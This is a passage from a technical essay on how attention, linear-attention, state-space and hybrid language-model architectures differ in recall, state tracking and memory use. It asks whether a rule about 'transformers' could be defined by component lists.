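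The same function can run as attention or as recurrence, so inspecting how the software runs would not solve the problem. A developer could demonstrate Mamba-2 with one algorithm and deploy it with the other.

According to Lahoti and colleagues, the original Mamba paper gives one formula for converting continuous time to discrete steps, but the released code uses a simpler approximation. A classification based on the paper would therefore describe a slightly different model from the one released.

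The names "attention" and "state-space model" also don't show whether Korbak and colleagues' argument about monitoring holds. It holds for Mamba-2, because the decay and writes depend only on the layer below, but the delta rule in Gated DeltaNet weakens it. A rule that allowed "attention" and banned "state-space models" could allow Gated DeltaNet and ban Mamba-2, even though the argument is stronger for Mamba-2.

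A definition based on what a layer computes avoids the renaming problem. If a rule requires each token mixer to exponentiate its scores and normalize the resulting weights over the tokens, Mamba-2 does not meet the requirement, whether it is called a state-space model or linear attention.

### Whether the two lineages still differ

Lahoti and colleagues argue that the state-space view remains distinct because it leads designers to different ideas. Linear attention treats the state as a store of keys and values and has no continuous time, so it doesn't suggest better ways of converting continuous equations to discrete steps. Rotations are a standard tool for describing physical systems but have no obvious meaning in a theory that treats the state as the solution to a fitting problem. They concede that the multi-input change is less tied to state-space theory and would work in other recurrent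 models.

State-space models and linear attention also differ in practice. Attention normally gives each head its own queries and keys, as does RetNet, whereas Mamba-2 shares one $B$ and one $C$ across heads and gives each head its own input. Dao and Gu tested such arrangements in models of about 126 million parameters. Mamba-2's arrangement had a perplexity of 11.66, compared with 12.62 for a counterpart of multi-query attention with the same number of layers and the same total state size. Methods for imitating softmax attention also worked poorly in Mamba-2. Adding the second power of the exponential series raised perplexity from 11.67 to 12.19, and adding a denominator made training unstable in most variants.

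State size used to separate state-space models from linear attention more clearly. In the example model, a state of 16 numbers for each of a layer's 8,192 channels would take 16 MiB in total, while 128 numbers would take 128 MiB, the same as linear attention. Mamba-2 made the larger sizes practical. State size doesn't explain all of its improvement over Mamba, however. Dao and Gu found that Mamba-2 did much better on a recall test even when both had a state size of 16, and they could not identify which change was responsible.

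Convolutions and gates no longer distinguish state-space models from attention models. Mamba, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet all apply a short convolution, which mixes each token with a few before it. Mamba-3 doesn't need one. At 440 million parameters, its perplexity was 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it. Mamba also multiplies the layer's output by a learned gate, much as Trinity Large does with softmax attention.

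Initialization is harder to judge. S4 grew out of research on memorizing a continuous signal and takes the initial values of $A$ from that theory. Attention has no equivalent matrix. But Mamba-2 reduces $A$ to one number per head, so little of the inherited structure is left to initialize.

These differences are good reasons to test Mamba-2 separately instead of assuming that results for linear attention apply to it, but they are a weaker basis for a legal boundary because designers can adopt each feature without the others. Designers have also changed the overall layout. Dao and Gu's standard Mamba-2 has no separate feed-forward blocks, whereas Mamba-3 alternates its state-space layers with feed-forward blocks, following the layout of Meta's Llama transformers. Apart from details such as normalization, a Mamba-3 model differs from a Llama model only in its token mixer.

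## What a fixed-size memory loses and gains

From full softmax attention to Mamba, each design differs from the next by a small change to the token mixer. Researchers have used two kinds of task to test whether these changes add up to a real break in what models can do. Recall tasks require a model to repeat something from earlier in the text, and state-tracking tasks require it to keep track of something that changes step by step. A fixed-size memory limits recall, but some recurrent layers can track changes that attention probably can't.

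### Why a fixed-size memory cannot copy everything

A memory of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ states. Once a model with such a memory has read a text, its output depends only on the memory's state, so two texts that lead to the same state get the same continuation. A 10-bit memory has 1,024 states, but there are 2,048 strings of 11 bits, so the model can copy at most half of them.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this argument into a theorem. If the memory has $|S|$ states, and a string consists of $L$ tokens drawn at random from $D$ possibilities, then

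$$P(\text{imperfect copy}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

The theorem assumes that the memory has finitely many states and that the model always picks the most probable token. It holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per update, so neither adding parameters nor improving the update rule can avoid it. Natural text is easier to copy than random strings because its regularities allow compression.

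A transformer does not have this limit because its KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that finds the previous occurrence of the last $n$ tokens and outputs the token that followed them. It can make a mistake only if some sequence of $n$ tokens occurs twice. For 300 random letters and $n = 5$, the chance of such a repeat is below 0.8%.

The bound is very loose for real models. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each random token carries 16 bits. If every layer of the example model used linear attention, its 128 MiB state would hold about 1.07 billion bits, enough in principle for 67 million random tokens, or 512 times its full context. Real models with a fixed-size memory fail on much shorter texts, so a shortage of bits can't be the main reason they fail.

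### How much models recall in practice

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models to learn the task. When they trained the models on strings of at most 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately. A transformer with a specially designed position encoding stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

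In another test, existing models had to find one person's number in a phone book. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text than transformers of the same size. In a related lookup test, the recurrent models' accuracy stayed perfect on longer strings when the item to look for came before the string rather than after it, because they could ignore everything that didn't match.

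Research on recall in ordinary text goes back to *Zoology* (2023) by Arora and colleagues. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), they argued that recall accounts for most of the difference in prediction quality between linear recurrent models and transformers. Arora and colleagues linked the recall problem to the size of the state in a follow-up, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*.

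Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, repeated the measurement with newer designs, including Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. They trained models of about 340 million parameters and picked out tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same text, such as a surname after an unusual first name. These made up 1.7% of tokens. On them, the four linear designs had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 higher than softmax attention, while on all other tokens the difference was between −0.02 and 0.04. The gap was widest, at 0.52 to 0.85, when a rare token reappeared at least 512 tokens later after the same preceding token, but it was at most 0.20 when the preceding token was different. Softmax attention is therefore better mainly at looking up an exact match far back in the text.

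Lindqvist and Orvieto measured capacity directly by training single layers to memorize random pairs of tokens. The number of pairs recalled grew in proportion to the size of the state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, or every 36 with a larger vocabulary. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. A DeltaNet layer of the size used in their language models recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens. If the same ratio held for the example model, one linear-attention layer could recall about 29,000 pairs. Copying random tokens took about 30 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, that is 40 times the minimum storage given by the counting argument.

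Ordinary training leaves much of this capacity unused. When Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a trained DeltaNet model a 2,048-token passage twice in a row, it predicted 56% of the repeated tokens, compared with 95.4% for softmax attention. On a longer passage, seeing the original hardly improved its predictions. After further training on copying, it predicted 99.8% of the tokens in repeated 4,096-token passages, but its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

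Lindqvist and Orvieto tested a milder intervention, which did less harm. During the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with distant context. The linear models then matched a normally trained softmax model on long-distance recall tokens, but their average perplexity on two language tests rose by 2.0. The result shows that a poor recall score can reflect a model's training as well as the size of its memory. It doesn't show that linear and softmax models are equally good at recall, because softmax models also benefit from this kind of training.

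### Why shuffled cups are hard for transformers

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the fifth. Someone swaps the cups in places 3 and 5, then the cups in places 1 and 3, and the ball ends up in place 1. The same two swaps in the opposite order would leave it in place 3. A model reading a long list of swaps therefore has to combine them in order. Following a chess game or a program whose variables exchange values is a similar problem.

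An older recurrent network can easily track cups as they are swapped by storing the current arrangement and updating it after each swap. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, a limit already known for transformers. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. Tracking any sequence of rearrangements of five cups is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer.

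The conclusion that transformers and Mamba can't track the cups depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. The theorem also assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a model with enough layers may still handle any given number of swaps. *M²RNN* (2026) adds that the limit applies to transformers without a chain of thought. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap can read it back and continue from there.

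The proof for state-space models covers layers whose matrix $A$ is the same for every token, as in S4, or diagonal, as in Mamba. Plain linear attention and Mamba-2 also meet these conditions. A diagonal matrix rescales each number in the state separately, and the order of rescalings doesn't affect the result, unlike the order of swaps.

To test the theory, Merrill and colleagues trained models to combine sequences of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that take an even number of swaps. A single-layer recurrent network learned the task at every sequence length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. But they also needed more layers for longer sequences on an easier problem that does belong to TC⁰, so the theorem explains only part of their difficulty.

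### How the delta rule can swap two numbers

The delta rule multiplies the state by $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}$, which need not be diagonal. For the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the result depends on the write strength $\beta$:

$$\beta = 1:\ \ \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad\qquad \beta = 2:\ \ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the state is (3, 5), a write strength of 1 changes it to (4, 4), and the original order is lost. A write strength of 2 changes it to (5, 3), which is the swap the cups problem requires. Researchers call doubling the original range of 0 to 1 "allowing negative eigenvalues". It adds no parameters and makes the cups problem solvable. Olmo Hybrid, a model from the research institute Ai2, uses the larger range, but Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear do not.

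Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, extended Kimi Delta Attention in the same way and also let its decay factors range from −1 to 1. A factor of −1 flips the sign of one number in the state, which is a reflection. Combined with the reflection that the delta rule performs at $\beta = 2$, it gives a rotation. With $k = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, for example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

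which turns the state by 90 degrees. Four such turns restore it, so the layer can count in fours, and other keys give other angles. Mamba-3 can also rotate its state, but only in fixed planes, where the order of rotations makes no difference.

Siems and colleagues proved that one Complex KDA layer can track all rearrangements of three or four cups, and the 60 even rearrangements of five cups, but not all 120. The negative result doesn't depend on the conjecture about TC⁰, but it assumes that updates never enlarge the state and that each head can reach only finitely many states. Three Complex KDA layers are enough for any number of cups, while the known method for Gated DeltaNet needs four. These counts apply when a single token can specify any rearrangement. If each token swaps only two cups, one DeltaNet layer is enough.

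The positive results assume exact arithmetic and don't show whether training will find the solution. Siems and colleagues trained single layers on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements and reported the best of three runs. Complex KDA did well on longer sequences with three and four cups, though its accuracy with four eventually declined. It failed to learn the 60 even rearrangements of five cups from ordinary random initial weights. A smaller model succeeded when the researchers set its initial weights close to the theoretical solution.

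The extra ability also had little effect on ordinary language tests. After training on 100 billion tokens, a Complex KDA model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 54.06% on nine tests, and a version with the usual ranges averaged 54.09%. The model did use the new ranges, mostly in its early layers, but the researchers don't yet know what it uses them for. Replacing a quarter of the layers with softmax attention had a much larger effect on recall. In the version with the usual ranges, it raised the score on one document-extraction test from 30.4% to 64.8%.

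Merrill and colleagues describe a task that needs both recall and state tracking. A program stores a long list of bits and five positions in that list, swaps the positions many times, and then reads the bit at one of them. A fixed-size memory can't hold a long enough list, and if the conjecture is true, a transformer can't follow enough swaps. Attention combined with Gated DeltaNet can do both if $\beta$ can reach 2. The proof uses a simplified form of attention that averages only the tokens with the highest score. In their experiments, the combined model stayed accurate as the task grew, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse.

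### Which words a recurrent layer helps to predict

Most text contains no lists of swaps, so the theory can't show whether recurrence helps with ordinary language. Ai2's Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid allow a fairly clean comparison because they each have about 7 billion parameters and their training was closely matched. Olmo Hybrid replaces Olmo 3's windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet. Both models have global layers, whose memory grows with the text, so the comparison is between recurrence and windows rather than between a purely recurrent model and a transformer.

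Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models gave to each token in articles, books, code and other texts. The hybrid's loss was lower by about 0.04 on words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and by about 0.02 on function words such as "the" and "of". When the next token continued a word-for-word repeat of an earlier passage, the hybrid's advantage shrank to nearly zero as the repeat got longer. The advantage also disappeared for closing brackets, which attention alone can match well.

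Ai2 suggests that state tracking may explain the gain on meaningful words, but the comparison doesn't test this. The gain is notable because the recurrent layers use little memory. Merrill and colleagues give a figure of 1.05 MiB for each layer, compared with 16 MiB for a 4,096-token window with eight key-value heads.

Among three smaller models with 1 billion parameters each, the purely recurrent one, which has no attention, did worse on repeated tokens than the transformer and the hybrid. On meaningful words that were not repeats, the recurrent model and the hybrid both did better than the transformer. In Ai2's scaling experiments, pure Gated DeltaNet ranked above a standard transformer and pure Mamba-2 ranked below it, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. This ranking fits the theory of state tracking, but other differences between Gated DeltaNet and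 Mamba-2 could also explain it.

### Memory that grows and memory that does not

Grouping the designs by one ability gives different groups from grouping them by the other. The last column of this table assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, that the number of layers is fixed, and that the model answers without a chain of thought.

| Design | Memory grows with the text | Can track five cups |
|---|---|---|
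| Full softmax attention | yes | no |
| Softmax attention with a window in every layer | no | no |
| Plain linear attention, Mamba, Mamba-2 | no | no |
| Gated DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2, Complex KDA | no | yes |
| Full attention combined with such layers | yes | yes |

Mamba is recurrent but has the same state-tracking limit as attention, so this limit does not separate transformers from recurrent models. Within the delta-rule family, the range of a single number can determine whether a model has this limit, and so how much it can keep track of without writing anything down.

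The clearest division is between models whose memory grows with the text and models whose memory stays fixed. A counting argument is enough to prove the limit on fixed-size memory, without any unproven conjecture, and better training can bring a model closer to that limit but not past it. Sparse attention that keeps every token has growing memory, as does any hybrid with a few global attention layers.

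The all-window version of the example model has bounded memory, even though its layers use softmax. The copying bound applies to it too, because Jelassi and colleagues' definition requires only a finite set of states, an update rule and an output rule.

Every deployed model has bounded memory because it accepts only a limited number of tokens. Below that limit, a fixed-size memory is still easy to distinguish from a growing one by measuring whether it grows as the text gets longer.

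## How hybrid models are built, and how much softmax attention they need

Hybrids combine softmax attention with linear-attention or state-space layers, and many of the large ones use softmax attention in a quarter or fewer of their token mixers. Designers have to decide how much softmax attention to use and where to put it. A small share is enough for most ordinary language tests, but recall depends on both the share and the kind of linear layer used.

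### Three layouts

The most common layout interleaves whole softmax attention layers with linear-attention or state-space layers. Jamba, a 2024 model from AI21 Labs, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 48 layers in 12 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax layer, as Raschka describes. Kimi Linear follows nearly the same pattern, with Kimi Delta Attention in the linear layers and latent attention in the softmax layers. The softmax layers can also be local. Samba, which Wang and colleagues mention, pairs Mamba with sliding-window attention, so its memory stops growing once the window is full.

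A second layout puts both mixers in the same layer. Hymba gives some of a layer's heads softmax attention and the rest state-space updates. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, runs attention heads and Mamba-2 heads side by side in every layer and combines their outputs. Both kinds of head take the same residual-stream vector as input, so they can run in parallel. Every layer then needs a KV cache, and the saving comes from having fewer attention heads per layer. Zhang and colleagues alternated whole layers in Kimi Linear instead, because this made the software simpler and training more stable.

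The third layout switches mixers at different positions in the text. *Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026) introduced Oryx, a Google Research design in which every layer can use either softmax attention or a linear mixer (Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet) for each token. The two modes share keys, values and more than 90% of the model's weights, but have separate query matrices. The layer writes each token's key and value to both a KV cache and a recurrent state, so either mode can take over at any point with a record of all the text so far. Training split each text into chunks of, for example, 128 tokens and randomly assigned about a quarter of the chunks to attention.

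Li and colleagues tested models with 1.4 billion parameters on retrieval from texts of about 2,000 tokens. In one test, Oryx processed the first 97.5% of each text with Mamba-2, then switched to attention for the rest and for the answer. It scored 43.9% on average, compared with 42.6% for an ordinary transformer and 30.4% for an ordinary Mamba-2 model. When it processed the text with attention and answered with Mamba-2, it scored only 30.5%. For these tasks, the model needs attention when it answers, but not for most of the reading.

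The comparison is not entirely even, because Oryx trained with twice the learning rate multiplier of the other models. Oryx saves no memory if it has to be ready to switch, since it keeps the whole KV cache as well as the recurrent state. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) describes a design that saves memory by assigning each chunk of text to one of the two mixers and keeping keys and values only for the chunks that go to softmax attention.

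### One token in a block of four layers

Suppose the example model uses Qwen3-Next's pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one grouped-query attention layer. It has 16 of these blocks, and each grouped-query layer has eight key-value heads. The model has read 100,000 tokens of a company's records and now reaches a question about an invoice number that appeared near the beginning.

In the first layer, each of the 64 heads decays its state, applies the delta rule and reads the result with the current token's query. The layer adds what the heads read to the residual stream. After the feed-forward block, the second and third layers do the same with their own states. The token's vector now contains information about the preceding text, but tens of thousands of later writes have probably blurred the invoice number.

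The fourth layer computes 64 queries, eight keys and eight values. It appends the keys and values to its cache and scores all 100,001 positions. The cached entries for the invoice number are unchanged, so a head with a matching query can give them most of its weight and retrieve the number. The layer then adds the result to the residual stream.

The linear and softmax layers help each other. Three linear layers mix in earlier text before the fourth layer computes its stored keys, so a key can reflect that the digits belong to an invoice from March. The fifth layer can then write the retrieved number into its recurrent state, where later tokens can read it without another search.

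For this token, the three linear layers read and rewrite 2 MiB each, while the softmax layer reads about 390 MiB. On texts shorter than 1,536 tokens, the softmax layer's cache is smaller than the three linear layers' states combined.

### How many softmax layers recall needs

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest controlled test of this question. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The models used six kinds of linear layer, including RetNet, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Some had no softmax layers, and the others had one for every 24, 12, 6 or 3 linear layers.

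The table gives their average results. The language column covers all six kinds of linear layer at both model sizes. The recall column covers four of the six and comes from RULER, a set of tests that includes finding items in long filler text.

| Linear layers per softmax layer | Language tests | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| No softmax layers | 47.2% | 25.6% |
| 24 | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| 12 | 47.8% | 34.0% |
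| 6 | 48.0% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 47.9% | 39.7% |

A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 42.3% on the recall tests. One softmax layer for every 24 linear layers therefore closed about half the gap, and one for every three closed most of it. Scores on ordinary language tests barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those could remove nearly all the softmax layers without noticing that recall had dropped.

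The paper's summary says that going from 24:1 to 3:1 nearly doubles recall, but average recall rises only from 33.8% to 39.7%. Individual results also fluctuate. DeltaNet scored 41.7% at 24:1, 35.2% at 12:1 and 42.6% at 3:1, so a difference of a few points between two ratios means little.

The kind of linear layer also mattered. RetNet, which uses a fixed decay, had almost no recall at any ratio of linear to softmax layers. HGRN2, which decays each channel of its state separately, scored 20.3% on its own but 43.4% with one softmax layer for every six linear ones. Gated DeltaNet scored 35.6% alone and 42.5% at the same ratio. A linear layer's performance alone is therefore a poor guide to its performance in a hybrid, and two models with the same share of softmax layers can differ greatly in recall.

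Wang and colleagues recommend one softmax layer for every three to six linear layers. Their models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, and they note that the same ratios may not suit larger models or texts of 128,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar optimum for Kimi Delta Attention. They compared ratios in 16-layer models trained with the same computing budget, measuring perplexity on text that differed considerably from the training data. Perplexity was 5.65 with three linear layers per softmax layer, 5.66 with one, and 5.70 with seven. It was 5.77 with only softmax layers, and worst, at 5.82, with one softmax layer and 15 linear ones. The best models mixed the two kinds of layer, but the differences are small and perplexity is a poor measure of recall.

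### Matched comparisons with full attention

Zhang and colleagues then trained three larger models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used latent attention in every layer, one combined it with Gated DeltaNet, and the third was Kimi Linear. Each had 48 billion parameters but used only about 3 billion for any one token, because each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks and a token passes through only a few of them. The long-text tests in the table used contexts of 128,000 tokens.

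| Test | Latent attention only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus, programming | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER, long texts | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2, long texts | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight scores on long texts | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

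Kimi Linear did best overall, which is strong evidence that a model with softmax attention in a quarter of its layers can match one that has it in every layer. But the abstract's claim of a sizeable advantage on all the tasks is too strong, because the model with full attention did better on LongBench v2 and two other long-text tests.

Position encoding made about as much difference as the hybrid layout. Kimi Linear's softmax layers have no rotary position encoding, because the linear layers already encode order. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the softmax layers, keeping the same ratio of linear to softmax layers, the long-text average fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below the model with full attention.

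In a separate experiment with five smaller model sizes, the full-attention model needed about 1.16 times as much computation as the hybrid to reach the same loss. In the published fits, however, the full-attention model's loss falls slightly faster as computation increases, and the two curves would meet at very roughly 2,000 times the computation of the largest test. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the fits are a reason not to assume that the hybrid's advantage carries over to the largest models.

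The gain in speed is clearer. With a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear processed a prompt 2.9 times as fast as the full-attention model. It generated tokens 2.2 times as fast when serving one conversation, and 6.3 times as fast when its smaller cache let the hardware serve more conversations together. Up to about 16,000 tokens, the two models processed prompts at about the same speed.

Olmo Hybrid is a second matched comparison. It replaces Olmo 3's windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet, so it has three linear layers for each softmax layer. Ai2 reports that it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with about half as many training tokens. This is a much larger gain than Kimi Linear's 1.16, but Ai2 counted the tokens needed to reach a score on one test, while Zhang and colleagues measured the computation needed to reach a given loss. Their baseline also had full attention in every layer. Both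 comparisons favour the hybrid, and each was made by the organization that developed the hybrid.

### Hybrids at large scale

Several companies now use hybrids for their main open models. The table lists only token mixers, whereas Nvidia also counts feed-forward blocks as layers and so reports 52 layers for Nemotron 3 Nano.

| Model | Total parameters | Linear or state-space layers | Softmax layers | Linear per softmax |
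|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 latent | 2.9 |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot AI) | 48 billion | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 latent | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5, largest version (Alibaba) | 397 billion | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 gated attention | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | about 30 billion | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 120 billion | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 5 |
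| Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | about 1 trillion | 7 in every 8, Lightning Attention | 1 in every 8, latent | 7 |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small (IBM) | 32 billion | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 grouped-query | 9 |

The ratios for the two Kimi models are slightly below three because both end with an extra softmax layer. According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3 uses softmax attention in every fourth layer up to layer 92, and again in layer 93. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Kimi Linear.

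In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear. He also describes z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash as a hybrid of Kimi Delta Attention with latent and sparse attention. Yandex trained *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* from scratch with Kimi Delta Attention and full attention. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 linear layers but replaces the 24 latent layers with sparse ones that read at most 2,048 selected tokens per query, so no layer attends to the whole text at once.

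K3 shows that a hybrid can compete with the best models. In Moonshot's model card, K3 has the highest of six scores on AA-LCR, the test of reasoning over long documents. It scores 74.7, compared with 73.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot says in its announcement that K3 is weaker than those two models overall.

Results like these can't isolate the effect of the hybrid layout. Moonshot says that K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but it credits changes to the feed-forward blocks, residual connections and training data as well as the attention layers. Ant Group reports that Ling 2.5 has 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens, but Raschka points out that this compares two complete systems. The matched experiments are better evidence for the layout itself, even though they used smaller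 models.

All these models have published weights. Most developers of closed frontier models, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, have not disclosed how the models' attention works, so outsiders can't tell how many of the strongest models are hybrids. An authority applying a rule about transformers to those closed models would need access to their designs.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

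MiniMax tried a hybrid at large scale and then abandoned it. MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, has more than 400 billion parameters and one softmax layer after every seven Lightning Attention layers. MiniMax-M2, released that October, uses softmax attention in every layer, and so does M2.5.

MiniMax explained its decision in a public post soon after M2 came out. In its earlier tests, hybrids had looked as good as full attention on common benchmarks such as MMLU, but at larger scale they were clearly weaker at complex reasoning that combines several pieces of information. MiniMax also found the software for linear attention less mature. Recurrent states were more sensitive to low-precision storage, and prefix caching and speculative decoding, two standard methods for efficient inference, were harder to support.

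The first reason fits Wang and colleagues' finding that losing softmax layers hardly affects scores on ordinary language tests. It may also reflect Lightning Attention more than hybrids in general. Lightning Attention uses the same fixed decay as RetNet, which had almost no recall at any ratio in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 use layers that can correct what they have stored and adjust their decay to the text. But Ling 2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, uses Lightning Attention at the same ratio as MiniMax-01, so not every developer has reached the same conclusion as MiniMax.

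A recurrent state makes prefix caching harder. When many requests begin with the same text, the software can process that text once and reuse the results. With a KV cache, it can keep the entries up to the point where two requests diverge and drop the rest. A recurrent state merges everything it has processed, so the software can resume only from a point where it saved a copy. Moonshot also had this problem with K3 and solved it by writing new caching software for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The company says that in coding work, over 90% of the input to its own service now comes from the cache, at a tenth of the normal price.

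### Three designs with nearly the same memory

With 48 linear layers and 16 grouped-query layers, the example model needs the following memory for its full context of 131,072 tokens:

$$\underbrace{48 \times 2 \text{ MiB}}_{96 \text{ MiB}} + \underbrace{16 \times 512 \text{ MiB}}_{8 \text{ GiB}} \approx 8.1 \text{ GiB}$$

The next table compares this with earlier versions of the model and adds one that combines linear layers with latent attention.

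| Token mixers in the 64 layers | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 grouped-query | 1 GiB | 32 GiB | 256 GiB |
| 64 latent | 0.28 GiB | 9 GiB | 72 GiB |
| 48 windowed, 16 grouped-query | 1 GiB | 8.75 GiB | 64.75 GiB |
| 48 linear, 16 grouped-query | 0.34 GiB | 8.1 GiB | 64.1 GiB |
| 48 linear, 16 latent | 0.16 GiB | 2.3 GiB | 18.1 GiB |

At the full context length, the latent, windowed and linear versions in the middle rows need nearly the same memory, although the latent version reduces memory use in all 64 layers and the other two reduce it in only 48.

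For long texts, saving memory is a weak reason to prefer linear layers to windows. Replacing the windows saves less than 0.7 GiB, because the 16 global layers account for nearly all of the total in both versions. The saving matters more to a service with many short conversations. Ai2's results suggest that linear layers can also improve the model's predictions. To save much more memory on long texts, designers have to shrink the cache of the remaining softmax layers, as Moonshot and Ant Group did by using latent attention in those layers.

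A rule that limited memory at 131,072 tokens would treat the three versions almost identically, although softmax attention does all the mixing between tokens in two of them and only a quarter in the third.

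## Defining a transformer by a list of parts

The simplest way to apply the example rule would be to attach a list of components to it. An inspector could then check each proposed successor against the list without measuring its memory or testing its recall. The 2017 paper is the obvious source for such a list, but engineers have since changed almost every part of the model it describes.

### What engineers have replaced

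The table sets the parts of the model that Vaswani and colleagues described beside later substitutes.

| Part of the 2017 model | Common substitutes | Models that use them |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Decoder alone | GPT-2, GPT-3, most current language models |
| Layer normalization | Root-mean-square normalization | Gopher |
| Position vectors added to the embeddings | Rotary encoding, or none | Llama 3, Kimi K3 |
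| One dense feed-forward block per layer | Mixture of experts: many small networks, of which each token uses a few | Kimi Linear, Kimi K3 |
| Plain residual connection | Wider or weighted connections | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 |
| Multi-head softmax attention | Grouped-query, latent, sparse or linear attention | Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K3 |

Some of these changes are tiny. Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a vector at a steady scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The root-mean-square version skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead. Before the learned scaling, layer normalization turns the vector (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and the root-mean-square version turns it into about (0.45, 1.34). *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the root-mean-square version as simpler and less computationally demanding,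 and notes that DeepMind's Gopher model uses it.

Kimi K3 alone accounts for the last four rows. According to Raschka, it has no position encoding in any layer, which he had not seen before in a frontier model. Other recent designs often use rotary encoding in their windowed layers and none in the global ones. K3's feed-forward blocks compress their large matrices, much as latent attention compresses keys and values. Its residual connections score the contributions of earlier layers and weight them accordingly, whereas the original transformer adds every update to one running sum with equal weight. This adds about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model, and gives a small but consistent improvement. DeepSeek-V4 widened its residual connections.

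If a transformer had to have exactly the parts in the left-hand column, no model on the right would qualify. Even GPT-2, from 2019, would be excluded, although the T in GPT stands for "transformer". GPT-2 has no encoder, uses a smoother activation function than the original in its feed-forward blocks, and normalizes vectors before attention instead of after it. A strict list also treats all changes as equally important, so a model would be disqualified for not subtracting the mean during normalization, just as it would for replacing softmax attention with a recurrent state.

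### How loose the list can be

The people who write the rule could make the list shorter or describe its parts more generally. This table applies four possible lists to six designs, including two versions of the example model:

| Design | Only the 2017 parts | Softmax attention in every layer, plus feed-forward blocks | Some softmax attention, plus feed-forward blocks | "Attention" plus feed-forward blocks |
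|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Example model, a window in every layer | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Example model, linear attention in every layer | no | no | no | yes, if linear attention is attention |
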